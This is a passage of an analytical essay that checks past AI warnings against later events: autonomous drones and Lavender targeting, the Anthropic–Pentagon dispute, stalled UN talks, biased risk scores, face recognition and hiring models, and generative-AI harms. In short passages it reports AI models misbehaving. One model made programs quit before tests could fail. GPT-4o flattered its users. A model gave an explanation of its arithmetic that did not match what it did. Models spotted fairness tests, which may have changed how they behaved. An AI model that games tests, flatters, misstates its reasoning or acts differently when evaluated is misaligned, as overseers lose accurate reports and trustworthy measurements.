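In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats the reported deaths of Russian soldiers as unconfirmed. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer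 Drones, update* adds that, by Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones sent back no video after switching modes. Any proof of the deaths would have to come from another source, such as a second drone watching from above. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the story.

Russia's V2U drone is a stronger case. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian engineers who took apart captured V2Us and found a computer able to run recognition software but no parts for an operator to control the drone by radio. If their analysis is right, the V2U meets the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* uses a stricter test, in which a machine receives only a goal and plans everything else itself, and concludes that nobody has fielded true autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

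The best-documented deaths occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia (Meduza, 2026). *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) attributes its account of the drone to Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, though specialists also examined the wreckage.

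Humans made more of the choices in this strike than that headline suggests. According to The Insider, Russian operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software chose a target only at the end of the flight. The developers had apparently trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching a tank. The case counts against Arkin's hopes, because a machine that follows orders does not protect civilians if its commanders send it to a petrol station.

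Software has helped choose human targets in Gaza without controlling any weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts check every target.

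Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon under the 2015 definition, since a person approved each target and a pilot dropped the bomb. But a person can hardly check a target in 20 seconds, so someone can be formally in charge and still leave the real choice to a machine.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

The 2015 signatories hoped that AI researchers would mostly refuse to build weapons, as most chemists and biologists do. Some companies did refuse for a while. In 2018, after its staff protested, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when Hassabis was running its AI research.

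Anthropic, a company known for its concern with safety, had done more military work than many people expected. In July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department, and American forces later used its language model, Claude, in the war with Iran. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

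American law does not forbid autonomous weapons. A defence department directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. The department said that it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons on principle, and he offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

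On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended mainly for suppliers with links to hostile states. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department, which it said kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related measure.

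The 2015 signatories pictured software inside a quadcopter. A large language model is too big and too slow to run on a small drone's computer. It is better suited to sorting intelligence and proposing targets, which is closer to what *+972* described in Gaza. The dispute also shows that a company can do little by refusing when the customer can turn to a competitor the same day.

### Thirteen years of talks

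Governments have discussed a ban mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. They have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2013, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The convention's parties set up an expert group in 2016. According to Just Security, only the 128 parties can vote, and because they decide by consensus, any one of them can block a decision.

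By 2019 the group had agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, reports that talks on a ban failed in December 2021 because the United States, Russia, Britain, India, Israel and other countries opposed it.

Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that the last of these passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted in favour the year before, voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it also opposed a separate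 resolution on military AI, saying that the resolution risked leading towards global governance.

Meanwhile the expert group argued about definitions. Bruun and colleagues explain that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain, Switzerland and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would exclude too many weapons. Russia could argue that the narrower definition did not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its operators identified the petrol station and its software picked out the tank.

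Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons. The convention's review conference followed in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states supported binding rules by the middle of the week.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a text that would have committed them to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions. Russia objected. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer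 robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding.

### Why no treaty followed

Russia could stop the talks in Geneva because they run by consensus. Other countries could have written a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but they have not. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some countries from building them, but it would not bind Russia, which makes the V2U.

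The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reports. Suppose that two rival countries each score 0 if neither builds the weapons and −1 if both do. If only one builds them, it scores 2 and its rival scores −3. Each country therefore scores higher by building them whatever its rival does, getting 2 rather than 0 if the rival doesn't build them and −1 rather than −3 if it does. So both build them and score −1, although they would have preferred 0.

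A treaty can solve this problem if countries can catch each other cheating. Cheating is harder to detect with autonomous weapons than with missiles or warships, because an army could remove the need for a pilot's approval with a software update. In 1995 the convention's members agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, but armies could easily manage without those lasers. They have more reason to want autonomous drones, because jamming in Ukraine cuts drones off from their pilots every day.

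Governments may also be less interested in limits than they were. Capacity reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit on military AI signed a declaration on responsible use, and that the United States and China did not sign. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Hegseth's call for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

### Scoring the concern

| Question | Weapons that choose their own targets will kill people | An arms race will make them cheap and common |
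|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | Partly | Partly |
| Through the technology named? | Partly | Partly |
| When expected? | Yes | Cannot tell |
| In proportion to attention? | No | Partly |
| Did the remedy fit? | Partly | Partly |

Three people died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, probably because of a weapon that automated part of the targeting decision. Other deaths are likely but unconfirmed. The letter's predicted timing was about right, since the reported test near Chasiv Yar took place nine years later.

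An arms race in drones is under way. CNAS's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) describes a rapid spread of cheap drones and growing reliance on autonomy on both sides. The signatories were also right that the parts would be easy to get. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a small Nvidia computer, which resellers sell in Russia although Nvidia does not. But most of the cheap weapons that armies now use in enormous numbers have human pilots, and even activists accept that autonomous ones are not yet widespread.

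Judged only by deaths so far, the debate gave too much attention to autonomous weapons and too little to remotely steered drones and target lists. This test is harsh on campaigners who wanted governments to act before the weapons spread. The official documents of the period, by contrast, gave too little attention to military uses, which the Stanford panel and the European Parliament left out almost entirely.

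A ban would have covered the V2U and the reported test near Chasiv Yar. It might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia strike, depending on what "meaningful human control" means, and it would not have covered Lavender or the drones that people steer. There is slight evidence that the warnings have restrained armies. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine requires human involvement in its drones' final decision to attack a person, though officials have been discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule.

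## Discrimination and unexplained decisions by algorithms

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution devoted a few lines to the risk that software would discriminate or make decisions nobody could explain. In recital H, Parliament noted that machine learning raised challenges for non-discrimination, due process and transparency. In recital Q, it called for human control and verification of automated decisions. Its only strong demand on this subject, in paragraph 12, was that people must always be able to reduce an AI system's computations to "a form comprehensible by humans". The White House's October 2016 report discussed fairness at greater length and mentioned the risk scores that some American judges used.

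A separate group of computer scientists, lawyers and journalists focused on these concerns. They began holding workshops on fairness and transparency in machine learning in 2014 and held their first full conference in 2018. Unlike most robot ethicists, they studied technology that courts, companies and police forces were already using.

### A risk score in Florida

COMPAS, a program from Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, courts used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained two years of these scores and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives their results and counts a medium or high score as "higher risk".

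| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the program biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, as the last row shows. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program cannot meet both standards of fairness if the groups reoffend at different rates and its predictions are imperfect.

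Suppose a program rates 100 people in each of two groups, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B later reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Reoffenders the program misses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

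A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to get one in group A as in group B. To reduce that likelihood to 10% in group A, the program could wrongly rate only five people there as high-risk. If it still rated 30 reoffenders as high-risk, the rating would be right for 30 out of 35 people in group A (86%), but for only 60% in group B.

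Northpointe's measure suits a judge who wants to know what a score means, while a defendant who will not reoffend is better served by ProPublica's, which gives the chance of a wrong rating. Chouldechova also worked out the effect of harsher penalties for worse scores. If a higher-risk rating in Broward County had meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have served about six days more, on average, than White ones.

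That calculation is hypothetical because ProPublica studied the scores, not how judges used them. Judges might have been more or less fair without the program. The data also record arrests, not crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the measured difference in reoffending comes from policing.

### Errors in face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people.

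| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised an overall accuracy of 94%, even though its error rate for darker-skinned women was one in five. The gap also appeared among the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, so poor photographs do not explain it.

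Later tests of programs that identify people, a different task from guessing gender, also found large differences between groups. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Many, but not all, of the programs it tested had this problem.

Individual cases show that people were harmed, which error rates alone do not. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security video. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a program many American hospitals used underestimated how ill Black patients were. The program used the predicted cost of care as a measure of illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white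 patients.

The largest scandal was in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. One input to the authority's risk model was whether a claimant was a Dutch citizen. The model only helped choose which claims to check, and officials caused much of the harm by applying very harsh repayment rules.

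### Language models as recruiters

Researchers now test language models as economists have long tested employers, by submitting identical applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, picked only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, but at least seven discriminated in the other direction, favouring Black names by up to 3 points.

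*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found no differences by race or gender after correcting for the number of comparisons. But when applications were identical apart from the candidates' names, the models usually recognised a fairness test, which may have made them behave better. The study therefore also used a mix of applications of varying quality. The models rarely described these as fairness tests, and the results still showed no clear bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) likewise found that models did not reproduce the known disparities in human assessments of pain.

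Other audits did find bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), stereotypically masculine wording in a job advert lowered the scores that six models gave women. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group, which may explain why tests using only names find less bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details.

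Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented applicants, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined a real online lender's prices. It found that an algorithm can produce racial and gender disparities even if its rules look neutral. The researchers had to estimate each borrower's race and gender because American law stops lenders from recording them for most loans.

### Workday and the AI Act

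The leading American case concerns Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. The court accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers, so applicants may be able to sue the software's maker as well as the company that rejected them (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

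Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from neutral-looking rules that disadvantage older people, HR Dive reports. In June, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

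The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Its makers must check their training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. In July 2026, *The National Law Review* reported that an amendment had postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Europe's main remedy is therefore still untested, although its older laws against discrimination continue to apply.

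### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defends anticipating harms, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that discriminatory algorithms have done less damage than readers of the research might have feared. He credits the researchers, who exposed the biases early, proposed ways to reduce them and argued against using the worst systems. He offers no data for the claim, but if he is right, their warning helped prevent some of the harm it described.

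It is hard to check whether the harm was smaller than feared, because the best-known warnings included no estimate of how many people algorithms would hurt. The harm may also look small because victims seldom find out about it. A rejected applicant, for example, does not see how the software scored the other applicants.

The best test of Lazar's claim would compare companies or places that acted on the warnings with similar ones that did not, and would count wrongful arrests or lost jobs, not just errors in a test. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to the *Gender Shades* audit, comes closest. Within seven months, all three companies named in the audit released new versions of their systems, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for that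 group.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that publicity made some companies improve their products faster. The original audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The audits also measured how accurately the products guessed gender, not whether they harmed people. In June 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon each said they would not sell face recognition to American police, in Amazon's case for a year. That could have prevented some wrongful arrests, but other suppliers kept selling it, and the protests over the murder of George Floyd probably influenced the three companies at least as much as the research did.

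British police had a warning about their facial recognition software and a partial solution, which they gave up. The software compares a suspect's picture with about 19 million custody photographs and can list only those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports the share of searches that returned a false match when the person in the picture was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women, it was 9.9%. Each false match could draw an innocent person with a similar face into an investigation.

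At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found fewer of the people who were in the database. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

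According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, trained staff must check every match, and the government has bought a replacement that can run without significant bias. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake.

Laws that require audits could provide better comparisons, if companies obeyed them. Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had published an audit.

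Lazar is probably right that researchers reduced bias in some products. The fall in bias against Black applicants after GPT-3.5-turbo also fits his account, though Gao and colleagues did not test why it happened. No good evidence yet supports his wider claim that early warnings explain why the total harm was modest.

### Can people understand the computations?

A lender that uses a simple score can easily meet Parliament's demand for comprehensible computations. Suppose it gives everyone 30 points, adds 40 for a steady job, subtracts 25 for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant with a steady job and one missed payment scores 45 and is refused. Without the missed payment the score would be 70, so the missed payment explains the refusal.

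Secrecy was the obstacle to explaining COMPAS scores. Northpointe told ProPublica that the scores took into account factors such as education and employment, but it did not disclose the calculations, which it considered proprietary.

A large language model's decisions are harder to explain, because it combines billions of numbers to produce each word and no single number stands for a missed payment. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the steps inside its Claude models, and said it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. The method also showed that a model's own explanation may not match what it did. One model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as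 children learn at school.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that language models assessing job candidates inferred race or gender from clues such as a candidate's college, and that the resulting bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Neutralising the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender while the model ran typically cut the gap between groups to below 1 percentage point. Engineers can therefore sometimes remove a bad influence on a decision without being able to explain the whole decision.

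Taken literally, Parliament's "always" would rule out large language models for any important decision. Parliament's other demand in paragraph 12, for the rationale behind a decision, is more practical. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain in plain terms how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, as in the missed-payment example.

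Even a true explanation of one decision can leave discrimination hidden. A recruiter's software might reject a Black applicant and correctly list lack of experience as the reason, while accepting White applicants with the same experience. Detecting this requires comparing many decisions, which is how Gao and colleagues found the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Scoring the concern

| Question | Algorithms will discriminate | People will face decisions nobody explains |
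|---|---|---|
| Did the harm occur? | Yes | Yes |
| Through the technology named? | Yes | Partly |
| When expected? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| In proportion to attention? | No | Partly |
| Did the remedy fit? | Partly | Partly |

The warning about discrimination by algorithms is the clearest success among these warnings, though most of the credit belongs to the fairness researchers. Parliament named the right technology but gave discrimination far less space than liability for robots. The researchers were describing software already in use, which is easier than forecasting, and neither they nor Parliament gave a date for the problems they warned about.

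Unexplained decisions have also harmed people, including the Dutch parents, many of whom could not find out why the tax authority had accused them. In the best-known cases, a company or government withheld its reasons, whereas Parliament had expected the machine's computations to be what made decisions hard to explain.

Parliament's call for human verification helps only if the people checking are willing to accept fewer matches, and British police forces were not. Audits that compared results across groups and named the companies involved worked better, but Parliament did not propose them. Its demand for a rationale has held up well in court, but its demand that people always be able to follow the computations still cannot be met for the largest models.

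## Generative AI, which the agenda left out

In the first numbered paragraph of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked for a common definition of a smart robot. Such a robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, and not be alive. Learning from experience was optional, but the robot had to have "at least a minor physical support". The servers running ChatGPT could arguably count as physical support, but then every computer program would meet the requirement, making it pointless.

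Parliament's principles on explaining decisions and keeping humans in control covered AI of any kind, but most of its practical measures, including the register, compulsory insurance and the designers' licence, were for robots. The register would have been hard to apply to a chatbot. Officials can give every delivery robot a number, but it is unclear how many chatbots they should count when millions of people use one program at the same time.

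Parliament dealt with cars, drones, care robots, surgical robots and implants in turn, treating each as a machine that did one job and needed its own rules. In 2017, engineers did mostly build AI for one job at a time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not play chess or answer a question. A team usually had to collect new examples and train a new model for each new task. Having a physical body seemed important because a machine that can cut or crash looks more dangerous than one that displays words.

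AI companies also expected robots. In June 2016 OpenAI published technical goals that included a household robot and a program that could understand language. By July 2021 it had disbanded its robotics team.

### What changed after June 2017

Four months after Parliament's vote, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. Most language programs at the time processed a sentence one word at a time, so they tended to lose information from the beginning of long sentences. The paper's new design, the transformer, compares words with each other directly.

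When a transformer processes "broke" in the sentence "The plate fell off the table and broke", it scores how relevant the other words are. Suppose that "plate" scores 3, "table" scores 1 and the rest can be ignored. The model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by their total. It then takes 88% of its information from "plate" and 12% from "table". The model learns how to calculate these scores during training.

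A transformer can make these comparisons for every word in a training text at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so engineers could train models on far more text than before. Nobody had to label the text, because the model is trained to predict the next word, and the text already contains the right answer. To predict well across the whole internet, a model has to learn a good deal about French, arithmetic and programming.

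In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University reported that these predictions improved steadily with scale. Each tenfold increase in computing power, if used efficiently, cut the models' prediction error by about 11%. Companies therefore had a reason to pay for much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, could attempt a new task without further training if a user described it or gave a few examples.

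The last change was in how the technology reached people. A care home that wanted a lifting robot had to buy, store and clean it. People could use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, on the phones and computers they already had, and the company could improve it for everyone at once.

### Why essays came before laundry

Roboticists had known for decades that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Frey and Osborne included manipulation among their bottlenecks to automation for the same reason. Few people expected machines' language abilities to get so far ahead of their physical skills.

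One cause was the supply of data. People had already put a huge amount of text and code online but had not recorded what their fingers felt while folding shirts. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If 1,000 robots each recorded one movement a second for ten hours a day, they would need almost 23 years to record 300 billion movements. A movement and a token are not equivalent, and simulations and videos can help, but the gap is very large.

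Code also has the advantage that a computer can run a program and check the result within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of problems. A robot learning to load a dishwasher works at the speed of real objects, and somebody has to put the dishes back and clear away any that break.

Mistakes on a screen also do less damage than physical ones. A writer can delete one bad sentence in 20 and still save time, but a household would not keep a robot that dropped one plate in 20.

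AI researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would master different tasks. Machine-learning researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026 and truck driving by 2027, but not to write a bestselling book until 2049. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median estimates of AI's chance of success within ten years were 55% for folding laundry and 25% for writing a history essay. Only 16 people answered the laundry question and 22 the essay question, so these estimates are rough.

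Chatbots were writing passable history essays by 2023. Companies have shown robots folding laundry, but the robots were mostly slow. Brooks expects the dexterity of humanoid robots in real use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

Parliament's mistake is easier to forgive because the specialists surveyed made a similar one. But Parliament wanted law for the next 10 to 15 years, and respondents to the 2017 survey expected machines to write essays well within that period. The survey came out three months too late to inform the resolution, but early enough to inform other documents of the time.

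### Harms that the agenda missed

**Sexual deepfakes.** Image generators can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes global outrage in 2026 over such images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate included images of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones.

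The EU's ban on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for this purpose and those sold without reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguards rule matters because a ban on specialised apps alone would have missed Grok, a general chatbot. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the legislator Michael McNamara says the victims are "overwhelmingly women".

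Some people in the debate about sex robots feared that the machines would encourage men to treat women as objects. People later used deepfakes to treat real women this way, with no robot involved. Parliament's rule that robots should be identifiable as robots would not have helped these women. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Act has required labels on deepfakes since 2 August 2026. A label may stop viewers from being fooled by a fake speech, but a fake nude can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

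**Fabricated answers.** A language model produces likely text, and a false statement can be likely. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that common tests make this problem worse by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost half a point, guessing would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.2, on average, and "I don't know" would score higher.

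Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from lawyers' court filings, because judges check the references. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material made up by AI, often nonexistent judgments. Parliament wanted machines to explain their decisions, but it did not consider that a machine might give a fluent explanation containing made-up facts.

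**Training data and authorship.** Developers trained models on books, pictures and articles, mostly without asking their creators. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a claim by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore did not decide whether developers should pay authors for training in general.

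In paragraph 18 of the resolution, Parliament said that existing intellectual property law could "be readily applied" to robotics, although some aspects might need specific consideration. In her 2016 draft, Mady Delvaux had asked for criteria to decide when works by computers or robots deserved copyright, but Parliament left this out of the final text. An American appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work, but courts still have to decide how much a person must contribute.

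**Schoolwork.** Parliament wanted schools to teach digital skills but did not discuss pupils getting a machine to do their work. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot while practising maths scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils who practised without one, but 17% lower in an exam where they couldn't use it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem, so the harm came from how pupils used the chatbot rather than from AI itself.

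**AI-run cyberattacks.** In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing passwords. Parliament had worried about hacking, but mostly about people hacking robots. In paragraph 39 it warned that someone might switch off an implant or wipe its memory.

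**Energy use.** Parliament did better on this subject, because paragraph 47 called for energy efficiency, renewable power and less waste in robotics and AI. It also expected robots to help the environment through smaller farm machinery and better routes. It did not mention data centres, the source of most of the new demand. In 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, a power grid serving 13 American states and Washington, D.C., estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for one year. Only part of that is due to generative models, because data centres also have many uses besides AI.

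Some other lines in the resolution also fit generative AI better than robots. Parliament described machines that choose trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts (recital AG), which is close to what companies now want from AI agents. Its warning about concentrated wealth fits an industry in which few companies can afford to train the largest models. Its remark that AI might surpass human intellect is much less fanciful than it seemed. But each of these points got only one sentence, and only the one about contracts led to a specific request for new rules.

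### What AI safety researchers expected

Some researchers at the time came closer to anticipating today's AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways machine learning could cause accidents, using an office cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, throw away a lost phone, put a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use harsh factory chemicals in an office. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

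Closing its eyes would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues were right that this was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to make programs quit before the tests could fail. The flattery that forced OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o was a milder case, since users' approval was a poor measure of good advice.

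One of the proposed remedies, a scoring model that predicts human judgements, is now a standard part of chatbot training. It saves people from checking everything an AI system does, but it also gives the system another score to exploit.

Amodei and colleagues also warned that a model could be confidently wrong when facing unfamiliar material. For example, they wrote, "a language model could output offensive text that it confidently believes is non-problematic". Fabricated answers are a similar problem, though chatbots also invent facts in reply to ordinary questions.

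The clearest miss in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was its claim that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". The European Parliament made nearly the same assumption when it treated harm as something done by machines with physical bodies. Families suing over companion chatbots allege serious harm from systems that could only produce words.

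*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and looks for gaps in the original framework. One limit is that the framework's definition of an accident requires a system to do something its designer did not intend, which excludes an app designed to undress women in photographs.

### What the security researchers expected

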